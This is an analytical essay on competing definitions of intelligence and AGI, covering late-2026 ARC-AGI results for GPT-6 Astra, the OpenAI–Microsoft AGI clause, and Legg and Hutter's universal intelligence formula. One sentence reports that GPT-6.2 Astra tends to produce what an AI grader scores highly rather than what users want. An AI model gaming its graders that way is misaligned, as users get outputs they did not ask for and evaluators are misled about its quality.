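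These verdicts need some caution. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring alone, and says nobody has tested whether other evaluators would reach the same ratings. All the evidence about AI systems comes from sources published in 2024 and 2025, and parts of it are now badly out of date.

### The same definitions in late 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He did not say which definition he meant. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

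Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, compared the claim with the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is about work. In its announcement, OpenAI highlighted a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning. EconoTimes (2026) notes that the company reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks. The evidence OpenAI highlighted therefore belonged to a different family from its official definition, much as in the invented claim.

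OpenAI followed this with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for the model, which were 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and either 70.3 or 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the test setup. The table applies the six positions to this model.

| Unit of achievement | Verdict on 2024–25 systems | Verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra | What remains unstated |
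|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | AGI, if the tasks are broad enough | The same, with stronger evidence | Which tasks and which people |
| Economic substitution | Undecided | Undecided | Which work, and how good a worker |
| Position on a scale | Emerging | Needs a new rating | Which tests, and how many tasks |
| Psychometric profile | Not AGI | Needs new scores in all ten domains | Whether memory outside the model counts |
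| Learning new skills | Not AGI | Open; the old evidence no longer holds | A pass mark, and how to count training |
| No threshold | No verdict | No verdict | Not applicable |

Results have changed most for the learning family of definitions. Aguilera Briones relied on the 24 per cent score from the 2025 competition. The fairest comparison is with the same competition a year later, when, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports, the winner scored 91.25 per cent on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and four teams passed 85 per cent. These scores and GPT-6.2 Astra's result remove the stated reason for denying that AI systems meet the learning definition.

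A perfect score on ARC Prize's tests doesn't show that a system meets its definition of AGI, because the definition covers any skill a human can acquire and the tests are a set of puzzles and games. ARC Prize describes its tests as measuring the gap that remains between AI and AGI, and builds a harder one as systems improve. A perfect score therefore means that the test can no longer be used to measure the gap. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called success on ARC-AGI impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected the model to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. Marcus also co-wrote the psychometric definition.

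Efficiency is hard to judge from the scores alone. The September model, GPT-6 Astra, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of ARC-AGI-3's levels, so by that measure it learns a new game faster than most people. But Chollet's definition also considers experience gained before the game, and a language model has read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime. Whether that counts against the model depends on how much of its training helps with the games, which the number of actions doesn't measure.

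ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in the adapted one. When ARC Prize reduced the model's reasoning effort to medium, the standard score fell to 38.6 per cent, while the adapted score was still 98.4 per cent.

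The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the gap to this surrounding software, since the model was the same in both cases. That is accurate, but it doesn't invalidate the higher score. A person playing one of the games doesn't lose their train of thought after every move, so the adapted setup is arguably the closer comparison with people. The standard setup is better for comparing models with each other because they all get the same minimal software. Both setups test a model together with software. The dispute is about whether AGI is a property of a model or of a system, and ARC Prize's definition refers only to "a system".

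The psychometric verdict depends partly on the same issue. If GPT-6.2 Astra earned full marks for on-the-spot reasoning and otherwise had GPT-5's profile, its total would be 60, three points above GPT-5's. The ARC-AGI results alone therefore cannot change the verdict to yes, and a zero for memory storage would rule out a yes even if every other domain were perfect. Reynolds thinks models that rely on very long inputs or external retrieval only fake a lasting memory. But if evaluators let a system save notes and look them up in a later session, it might earn points that the model alone could not.

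Mowshowitz's evidence on the economic value of GPT-6.2 Astra is mixed. The model is substantially ahead of its nearest rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on GDPx, a benchmark that includes healthcare and insurance tasks. But Mowshowitz thinks that, although it solves extremely hard problems, it has great difficulty working out what its user wants. It also seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended.

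A high benchmark score may overstate how useful a model is to an employer, and no single benchmark covers "most economically valuable work", the standard in OpenAI's charter. Whether a model meets that standard also depends on which workers it is compared with. Suppose a model analyses a firm's accounts better than the contractors the firm could hire, but worse than the firm's own staff. The model passes on that task only if "humans" in the charter means the contractors.

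On the *Levels of AGI* scale, the old rating of Emerging is probably too low for GPT-6.2 Astra. The framework requires a general system to be able to learn new skills, and the model's ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence that it can. To qualify as Competent AGI, it would have to match at least the median skilled adult on a wide range of tasks. A model that has trouble understanding what its user wants may fall short on some professional work, but Morris and colleagues don't say how many such failures a Competent system may have.

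### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a lot of money depended on this choice of definition. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to Willison, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. Initially, OpenAI could decide when that had happened.

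The charter's definition was too loose for a contract of this kind. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on another one in 2023. Under it, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Like the charter's definition, this one is economic, but it measures profit rather than work. A narrow system that was extremely good at selling advertising could in principle meet the profit test without being general, and a system that did most of the world's work might not meet it if competition kept prices close to costs.

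In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify OpenAI's declaration of AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service, would last until AGI. The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would also last until the panel verified AGI, according to OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a definition that was easy to meet, and Microsoft from a demanding one. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition had not changed, but they did not publish it.

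The current terms date from April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

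Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the published terms don't include a reason for the change or specify whether the expert panel still has a role. Brockman's remarks in September support Willison's reading. Siegler writes that when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

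If the October 2025 terms had still applied, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, which could not have decided from test results alone. A score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant if AGI means learning new skills efficiently, but almost irrelevant if it means earning $100 billion. The two companies avoided this problem by renegotiating. Aguilera Briones points out that a government that has adopted another organisation's threshold has no comparable say in how that organisation revises it.

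## Why the definitions disagree

OpenAI and Microsoft could end their disagreement about AGI by rewriting a contract, but researchers can't settle the meaning of "intelligence" or "AI" that way. They have offered at least six explanations of why their definitions differ, and these lead to different advice. If the disagreement is only about wording, someone can translate the definitions into one another. If the science is young, it makes sense to wait. If people want different things from the word, neither translating nor waiting will help.

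### Different words for one idea

According to Legg and Hutter, many definitions of intelligence "actually say the same thing but in different words" once people interpret them suitably. If so, definitions that look different should agree on whether a particular person, animal or machine is intelligent.

Some entries in their collection pass this test. Ben Goertzel defines intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", and J. A. Horst defines one kind of intelligence as successful, goal-achieving performance in a complicated environment. A machine that met one of these definitions would very likely meet the other.

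A retired historian who knows a great deal but can no longer form new memories partly meets V. A. C. Henmon's definition, which covers both the capacity for knowledge and "knowledge possessed", but doesn't meet Schank's, which requires getting better over time. Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to use limited resources optimally to achieve goals. Under this definition, a program that needs a thousand times more computing power than another to reach the same goal is less intelligent. Horst's definition doesn't distinguish between the two programs.

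Legg and Hutter could reply that a shortage of time or computing power is part of the environment, so Horst's definition already covers it. But adding enough to each definition can make almost any two agree. The claim that the definitions agree is convincing for groups of similar definitions but weak for the whole list.

People also create the opposite verbal problem by using one word for several ideas. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, cites conflicting verdicts on language models as an example. The researchers who investigated GPT-4 in 2023 thought it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that such models are intelligent and understand language as people do. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has said that they are not as smart as a house cat. Other critics object that the models need far too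 many parameters for what they do. Nguyen thinks these people have different facets of intelligence in mind, such as performance, reasoning and efficiency, and that a separate word for each would make the debate more precise.

Using separate words for performance and efficiency would clearly help, since a system can do well on a test and still be wasteful. Separate words would help less with Hinton and LeCun, because Hinton says that the models understand and LeCun says that they don't understand the world. Nguyen would also divide "understanding", because some people judge it by behaviour, some by a system's internal states and some by its connection to perception and action. But even if Hinton and LeCun agreed to talk about internal states, they could still disagree about which states a language model has. Nguyen accepts that only further research can answer such questions.

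### A young science

Another explanation is that good definitions come late in a science's development. Wang partly accepts this, noting that the boundaries of physics, chemistry and biology formed gradually, without a definition at the start. On this view, definitions of intelligence should converge as researchers learn more about it.

The state of AI research gives this explanation some support. Nguyen points out that reliable technology usually followed theory in older sciences, whereas AI developers build systems that work before anyone can explain why they work. A field with so little theory of its subject might well lack a good definition of it.

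There is little evidence of convergence, however. Psychologists still gave different definitions of intelligence in 1986, 65 years after the symposium of 1921. Recent definitions of AGI, written about seventy years after the Dartmouth proposal, also differ in what they measure. Seventy years may be a short time for a science, but anyone who defends the explanation on that ground needs a sign of maturity other than agreement. Otherwise, no amount of disagreement could count against the explanation.

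Aguilera Briones argues from the dispute over GPT-4 that more evidence about machines may not be enough to settle the disagreement. The two sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence, so more tests would not have resolved the dispute. A new theory might resolve it by giving people a reason to change what they want "intelligence" to cover, as zoology did with "fish". Wang sees a further obstacle in AI researchers' failure to agree on which problems they are studying. Rival theories are normal in science, but researchers in other fields agree on the problems.

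Even a mature science sometimes has to choose a definition rather than discover one. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, mentions an astronomical organisation that tried to make the definition of "planet" more precise. Astronomy is a very old science, but its researchers still had to decide what the word meant. Official definitions of "AI system" have also become more alike, but because they borrow from the OECD, not because the theory of intelligence has advanced.

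### One name for several goals

Wang thinks the definitions disagree because "AI" covers several research goals, which he sorts into the five types described earlier. If he is right, people who share a goal should tend to define AI alike, and people with different goals should keep disagreeing even when they accept the same facts.

The term "artificial intelligence" covered a mixture of projects from the start. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) notes that the Dartmouth organisers planned to work on programming languages, computational complexity, neural networks and self-improving machines, among other things. Bender, a linguist, thinks they needed a term that would tie these projects together, appeal to a funder and distance them from Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field of cybernetics.

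Even people who agree that AI should be general can have different goals. Bender distinguishes three things that researchers mean by generalisation:

- a system works on data that its developers didn't use to build it
- developers can train the same type of algorithm for many different tasks
- a system can learn as flexibly as a person

A spam filter that correctly sorts next month's mail generalises only in the sense that it works on new data. Its developers could call it a success, while someone trying to build a flexible learner could see it as no progress.

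Researchers disagree about whether this variety is good for the field. Wang contrasts two presidential addresses to AAAI, a professional association of AI researchers. In 1998, Randall Davis welcomed the variety and described AI as the study of "the design space of intelligences". In an address published in 2006, Ronald Brachman worried about fragmentation. He thought intelligence had many dimensions and that researchers had to consider how its components would work together in a whole system.

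In 2016, a panel convened by Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence took a view closer to Davis's. AI100's *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021) reproduces the panel's statement that the lack of an agreed definition "probably has helped the field to grow". Researchers had a rough sense of direction and got on with the work. This is a conjecture, because the panel didn't compare AI with a field that had started from a strict definition, but it is plausible, since researchers could try a new method without first proving that it was AI.

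Loose vocabulary can also help methods spread. "Planning" has an exact meaning inside a particular program, but AI researchers have also used it for almost any purposeful behaviour. They could therefore take a technique developed for programs that write stories and use it in programs that design machines. But the loose usage also made alternatives hard to discuss, because anyone who denied that people act by planning, in the technical sense, seemed to be denying that their behaviour had any order.

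The panel and Brachman could both be right, because a field can grow quickly while its parts drift apart. Brachman's worry applies less now than it did in 2006. General-purpose language models translate, answer questions and write software, tasks that separate groups of researchers used to work on. Developers combined these tasks in one system without first agreeing on a definition, but researchers would still need a shared one to decide whether such a system is intelligent.

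Different research goals can't explain all the disagreement. The psychologists of 1921 were all writing about human intelligence and how to measure it, and they still defined it differently. Different goals also don't explain why the groups pursuing them keep competing for the same name.

### A boundary that moves

A well-known complaint is that people stop calling something AI once computers can do it. This tendency, often called the AI effect, could explain why definitions from different periods disagree. Someone writing in 1970 and someone writing today may both use "AI" to mean "the clever things that computers can't quite do yet" but have different things in mind.

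The complaint is at least as old as Bertram Raphael's remark about unsolved problems, which Donald Michie reported in 1971. *Quote* (O'Toole, 2024), a quotation researcher's message to a mailing list on American English, traces fifteen versions of the idea. Two appeared in books in 1979. Pamela McCorduck wrote that each time a computer learned to do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said that it wasn't thinking. Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet".

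Tesler's *CV* gives his original wording, from about 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was talking about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence. When a machine or an animal does something clever, these people have to call it something other than intelligence. Hofstadter's version turned this remark about human pride into one about the name of a research field.

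The best-known version, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is usually attributed to John McCarthy. The earliest attribution that O'Toole found is from October 2011, after McCarthy's death. But Rapaport's list includes a 1992 newsgroup message in which Randy Crawford quoted the line "AI is everything we can't do with today's computers", which he had heard doubtfully attributed to McCarthy. This suggests that people linked McCarthy with the idea during his lifetime, though not with the famous wording.

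These sayings differ on why a program stops being called AI. For Raphael, it stops once someone has solved the problem. In two anonymous versions from 1982, the reason is usefulness ("If it's useful, it isn't AI") or understanding ("If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI"). Large language models are useful and solve many problems, so by most versions they should have stopped being AI, but they still qualify by the version about understanding because nobody fully understands how they work.

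The effect has real cases, such as O'Toole's example of programs that factor polynomials, integrate and differentiate, which were an early goal of AI research and now belong to the study of algorithms. But there are many counterexamples. Bender's list of technologies that people still call AI includes chess programs, machine translation, automatic transcription, recommendation systems and software that matches photographs of faces, all of which work and have been around for years. Chess programs also count against the version about understanding, because programmers understand how a search through possible moves works. Most of the researchers surveyed by Krafft and colleagues also counted working products such as Siri and licence plate readers as AI.

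The boundary has also moved in the other direction, because use of the label depends on fashion as well as technical success. According to Bender, when AI was unfashionable and poorly funded, researchers kept working on the same practical problems, often without using the name. Now that AI is popular, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, complain that people apply the term to virtually any system that automates a complex task. Wang describes "AI" as a label that researchers add or drop according to its public image.

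Ten of O'Toole's fifteen versions date from 1982 to 1988, and O'Toole suggests that the attitude may be obsolete. The dates are weak evidence of this, because someone tracing a saying looks for early examples. Still, the Stanford panel's 2016 prediction that the pattern would continue has not been very accurate so far, at least for language models.

A moving boundary can explain why a definition from 1971 covers different programs than one from 2026, but not why people writing at the same time disagree.

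### A word of praise

People who call something intelligent usually mean it as a compliment. This could make the disagreement permanent, for reasons that the philosopher Gallie (1956) gave in *Essentially Contested Concepts* when discussing art, democracy, social justice and religion. He thought that some disputes about words are genuine, and that the people in them have respectable arguments, even though no argument can settle the dispute.

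He illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. There are no points and no official judges. One team concentrates on bowling fast, another on bowling straight, and others on height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they sincerely think it plays the game best, and they try to win over everyone else.

Gallie gave five conditions that define an essentially contested concept, then added two that justify continuing to use it. The table applies all seven to "intelligence".

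| Gallie's condition | In the bowling game | For "intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| The word credits someone with a valued achievement | Playing the game best | Met in ordinary use |
| The achievement has several parts, but people value it as a whole | Speed, direction, height, swerve and spin | Met: reasoning, learning, planning and so on |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Some admire speed most, others direction | Met |
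| The achievement can change in ways nobody can predict | A team adapts its style to new conditions | Met: language models have raised new cases |
| Each side knows that others contest its use, and has some grasp of their criteria | Supporters argue with rival supporters | Met in debates about AGI, less clearly elsewhere |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example | An earlier team that they all try to follow | Doubtful |
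| Competition plausibly helps to develop what was good in that example | Rivals push each other to bowl better | Possible |

Aguilera Briones also finds that intelligence has several of these properties, but leaves open whether the rival sides share an original example. Gallie added that condition to answer the serious objection that the fast bowlers and the straight bowlers might be playing different games without noticing. He replied that they are competing for the same title if each style developed from the play of a team they all accept as a model.

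The obvious model for intelligence is the human mind. Everyone in the debate agrees that people are intelligent, and Wang rejects any definition that an average person would fail. But Gallie's teams also agree that the original team played the game as it should be played, and many AI researchers don't see human thought as an ideal in that way. Someone who builds a chess engine to win, for example, has no reason to reproduce human mistakes. Gallie was fairly relaxed about requiring a shared model, and accepted that art has had several independent traditions, so "intelligence" may come close enough to meeting the condition. AGI comes closer still, because most definitions of it use human ability as the standard.

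There is some evidence that competition has been productive. Chollet's objection to measuring skill led to the ARC-AGI tests, and developers have since built systems that do far better on them. But Gallie's condition is stricter, since it must be plausible that competition develops the original achievement as well as circumstances allow. He also warned that competition might do too much harm, and the fragmentation Brachman feared would be one such harm.

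The legal term "AI system" doesn't meet even the first condition. An official who classifies a product as an AI system is deciding which rules apply to it, not praising it. Gallie's account therefore can't explain why statutes define the term differently.

Where the account applies, it predicts that evidence will not settle the dispute. Gallie wrote that essentially contested concepts are never defeated, whereas scientific theories usually are, sooner or later. The reaction to recent ARC-AGI results fits this prediction, since some people took them as a sign of AGI and others did not. However, Wang's explanation also predicts this disagreement, because people with different goals will want different evidence.

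### A label for unrelated technologies

Bender goes further than Wang and says that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Bender argues that programs for playing chess, translating text and predicting the shapes of proteins are separate systems, each built for a particular purpose, and that grouping them together makes it look as if one flexible machine can do everything. In Bender's view, general definitions fail because they rely on the unclear idea of human intelligence or on a vague similarity to people. For instance, Bender asks whether a system is AI if it can do one thing that previously only people could do, or only if it can do everything they can.

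The argument was stronger when every task needed its own program. Face-matching software is still typically built for one job, but a general-purpose language model can translate a letter, suggest a chess move and write a computer program. The methods have also become more alike. Most of the technologies on Bender's list, including translation, protein structure prediction and face matching, now use neural networks trained on data. Bender acknowledges that some of the systems share components.

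Wood and colleagues base a similar argument on military technology. They describe systems that support decisions, control weapons, help with logistics and handle administration, and they show that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. Clearview AI, for example, built its facial recognition system from billions of images taken from the internet, a practice of uncertain legality, but this objection doesn't apply to a program that schedules deliveries of spare parts. Wood and colleagues conclude that researchers and officials should name the particular system they mean and avoid the term "AI" as far as possible.

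This is good advice for anyone deciding whether to use a particular system, but it doesn't show that the general term is useless. Wood and colleagues still need the term to say what their article is about. They adopt a working definition from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which describes engineered systems that produce outputs for human-defined objectives, learn from data and improve their own behaviour. They prefer this definition to Russell and Norvig's idea of a machine that does the right thing, partly because a toaster that toasts bread properly also does the right thing. Bender doesn't propose a definition, but also recommends giving a working one for the purpose at hand.

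Wood and colleagues also quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who compares AI to electricity, a general technology with many applications. The comparison supports their point that people should judge each application separately, since someone can object to the electric chair without objecting to electric kettles. It also suggests why a broad term can be worth keeping. We still need a word for what powers both, and some safety rules apply to all wiring.

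A word can be useful even if its meaning is vague. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* gives the example of "water", which is vague about how many minerals the liquid can contain. People can still use the word because they rarely need to know the exact limit. Vagueness about AI becomes a problem when something depends on whether a borderline system counts as AI, such as whether a firm has to follow a law.

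### Which explanations can hold together

Three of the explanations fit together. If researchers with different goals share a name, it will cover a mixture of technologies, and each group can adopt or drop it as the name's reputation changes. Wang and Bender agree on many of these facts but differ mainly about what to do. Wang wants each project to state its own definition of AI, while Bender thinks the shared name misleads the public. The moving boundary also fits the idea that "intelligent" is a word of praise, since on Tesler's account people move the boundary because they don't want to share that praise with machines.

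Other combinations of these explanations are impossible, at least for the same dispute. The verbal explanation can't be true of the cases Wang describes, because if the definitions all meant the same thing, the projects that follow them would have the same goal. It can still be true within a group of researchers who share a goal. The young-science explanation implies that researchers will eventually agree, while Gallie's implies that they never will. The young-science explanation also conflicts with Raphael's remark, taken literally. If AI consists of unsolved problems, each part leaves the field as soon as it matures, so the field as a whole can never mature.

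It is harder to tell whether definitions differ because people have different goals or because they are contesting a word of praise. A team that models the brain and a team that builds a route planner have little to argue about once they see that they want different things. But two people who both want a machine with the general ability of a human adult have a real dispute if they disagree about how much memory matters. One test is to give each goal its own name and see whether people still argue. Gallie observed that disputes about art and democracy continue even after everyone has seen that these words have several uses.

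The dispute about AGI has likewise continued even though its rival definitions are public. But a company might defend its use of "AGI" because the term attracts investors, whether or not it believes its definition is the best one. Gallie distinguished genuine disputes from conflicts of interest in which the arguments are only a cover, and an argument's persistence isn't enough to tell which kind it is.

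## Legg and Hutter's single definition, drawn from their collection

Legg and Hutter end their collection with a single definition that combines the three recurring features described earlier. They say that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". If this definition could cover most of the others, the reasons for disagreement would matter less. They also turned it into a formula, which makes its implications much easier to see.

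### How they reached the sentence

Legg and Hutter's single definition is older than their collection, which dates from June 2007. Legg and Hutter (2006) derived it from six definitions in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. In *Universal Intelligence*, the long paper that explains the formula, they derived it from ten, which they chose because they saw "a similar perspective" in them. Five definitions appear in both groups. The single definition is therefore based on a small and favourable selection, although Legg and Hutter had been collecting definitions for years and probably knew many of the other entries.

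Legg and Hutter argue from the wording of the definitions. S. S. Colvin wrote that an intelligent person can learn "to adjust himself to his environment", which requires an individual and something outside that individual. W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience" implies that the individual can do better or worse, so they argue that there is an objective. Nobody would need to learn in a fully known environment, so an intelligent agent must be able to deal with a range of environments it can't entirely anticipate.

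The step from profit to goals is the weakest. David Wechsler's phrase "act purposefully" comes close to mentioning a goal, but the word "goal" appears in none of the six definitions and only one of the ten, Robert Sternberg's. Legg and Hutter's separate reason for including goals is that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe that intelligence. This is a good reason for someone who wants to measure intelligence, but it isn't evidence that psychologists had goals in mind.

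The formula also has an origin outside psychology. Hutter had already devised an agent called AIXI and a ranking of agents that puts AIXI at the top, and Legg and Hutter describe their measure as a variant of that ranking. His earlier theory may have influenced which features of the definitions they considered essential.

### What the sentence keeps and what it drops

Some entries in the collection match Legg and Hutter's definition almost word for word. David Fogel calls a system intelligent if it "generates adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments", and the psychologist Dean Simonton refers to "successful adaptation to a wide range of environments".

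Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" doesn't fit Legg and Hutter's definition. *Universal Intelligence* objects that it only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter regard reasoning, planning and similar capacities as causes and intelligence as their effect, so an agent that got the same results without abstract thought would be just as intelligent. For the same reason, their definition leaves out lists of mental processes and Hans Eysenck's "Intelligence A", the biology of the brain. It includes V. A. C. Henmon's "knowledge possessed" only to the extent that the agent can use the knowledge, since otherwise a library might count as intelligent.

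Cultural value is harder to fit into Legg and Hutter's definition. Anne Anastasi defines intelligence by what people need to survive and advance in a particular culture, and Legg and Hutter can accommodate this by treating culture as part of the environment. But Howard Gardner requires the problems or products to be ones that a culture values. A machine that sorted gravel by colour very well would achieve its goal even if nobody valued the result, so its success would count towards its intelligence under Legg and Hutter's definition but might not under Gardner's.

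Legg and Hutter are sympathetic to Edwin Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests measure. They suggest that if intelligence is a general ability that appears in many kinds of performance, the abstract problems in intelligence tests may be the most concrete way to describe it. But they don't think human tests are enough for machines, because a computer could use a separate program for each type of IQ question and get a respectable score, yet be useless for anything else.

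### Are learning and understanding implicit?

An example supports Legg and Hutter's view that learning is implicit in their definition. Suppose the left button gives a reward in one environment and the right button gives it in another, and the agent can't tell beforehand which environment it is in. If it always presses left, it will get every reward in the first environment and none in the second. To do well in both, it has to try a button and adjust to the result.

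This shows only that a high score requires behaviour that improves with experience. An agent that never improves can still have a little intelligence, and even a high score doesn't require an inner process of learning. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in a huge table. With a suitable table, an agent could respond correctly to every possible history of events and so appear to learn. *Universal Intelligence* accepts that such an agent would be intelligent, though absurdly inefficient.

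Legg and Hutter treat understanding in much the same way. If it affects performance, their measure already counts it, and if it doesn't, they see no practical reason to care. This position is consistent, but it replaces the dictionaries' idea of understanding instead of capturing it. The philosopher John Searle argued that a system could produce all the right answers without understanding them, and anyone who agrees with him will think the definition leaves something out. The definition is best read as an explication in Carnap's sense, one that keeps the part of the everyday concept that is useful for building machines.

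### The formula

In the formal version, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of a game in which someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads there will be. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins the agent should always guess one head, but it should change its guess if the coins turn out to be heavily biased.

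The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses an action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all computable ones. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward, so games of chance are included.
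- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. No environment can pay more than 1 in total.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on a particular general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves it.
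- Σ means that the weighted rewards are added together, and Υ is the total.

The set of environments is infinite, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

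An environment's simplicity is different from its ease. An environment could have very complicated observations and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent did. It would be easy for every agent, but its complexity would make its weight tiny.

The formula gives Deep Blue a very low score because chess is only one fairly complex environment. Deep Blue scores lower than a basic program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. Legg and Hutter are happy with this, since they want to measure generality. They are less sure how well people would score, because human brains are specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score as well as people. If so, the formula would come close to failing Wang's requirement that a definition of intelligence count an average person as intelligent.

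### Three environments and two agents

Suppose there are only three environments. Repeat rewards the agent for always pressing the same one of two buttons, Alternate rewards it for switching buttons each time, and Chess rewards it for winning chess games. One agent is a simple learner that finds patterns quickly but plays chess very badly. The other is a chess engine that presses buttons at random outside chess. All the numbers are invented, and a real description of chess would need far more than three bits.

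| Environment | Learner's reward | Engine's reward | K and weight, machine A | K and weight, machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit, 1/2 | 3 bits, 1/8 |
| Alternate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 2 bits, 1/4 |
| Chess | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 1 bit, 1/2 |

On machine A, the learner scores 0.45 + 0.225 + 0.0125 = 0.6875 and the engine scores 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.1125 = 0.4875, so the learner is more intelligent.

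Machine B has a built-in command for chess but needs a longer program to describe Repeat. The agents behave as before, but their ranking reverses: the learner now scores 0.1125 + 0.225 + 0.05 = 0.3875 and the engine scores 0.0625 + 0.125 + 0.45 = 0.6375. Without weights the agents would tie at 1.9 each, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from the choice of machine.

### The choice of reference machine

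The choice of reference machine can change the weights greatly, although Kolmogorov complexity is usually defended on the grounds that the choice makes little difference. Any general-purpose computer can imitate another with the right translation program, so changing machines can't change K by more than the length of that program. But each bit added to or taken from K halves or doubles the weight. Two bits change a weight by a factor of four, which was enough to reverse the ranking above, and a hundred bits would allow a factor of about 10³⁰.

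Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of reference machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on its first action. In their example environment, one opening action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always the maximum, and another leads to "hell", where it is always zero. A suitable reference machine can give this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. An agent that happens to open with the right action then scores above 0.999, and one that opens with the wrong action scores below 0.001, whatever else either agent can do.

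Someone who chooses which action leads to heaven can give AIXI a score close to zero, even though AIXI is by definition the most intelligent agent on its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter also show that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". This is a concession from Hutter, who helped invent the measure. *Universal Intelligence* had listed objectivity among its advantages, though it admitted that the reference machine could affect the ranking.

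One solution is to use a simple machine that nobody has rigged, but Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found a way to identify a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to do so by working out how easily machines imitate one another, and proved that his calculation has no stable answer. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but someone still has to choose the standard. This restriction might not prevent rigging either, because the translation program can be short if the favoured agent is simple, such as one that does nothing.

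Dropping the weights wouldn't help, because no agent would then rank above any other. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one, since every agent has some environments that reward exactly what it does.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, question the weights even for a natural machine. They welcome the attempt to judge decisions in a wide range of environments, but they find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. They accept simplicity as a practical aim in designing algorithms, but not as a guide to what the world is like. Legg and Hutter could correctly answer that the weights of an infinite list must eventually shrink if their total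 is to be finite, but this doesn't explain why each extra bit should halve the weight. Their other answer, that the weights reward agents for using Occam's razor, helps only if using it is intelligent.

### Computation, resources and reward

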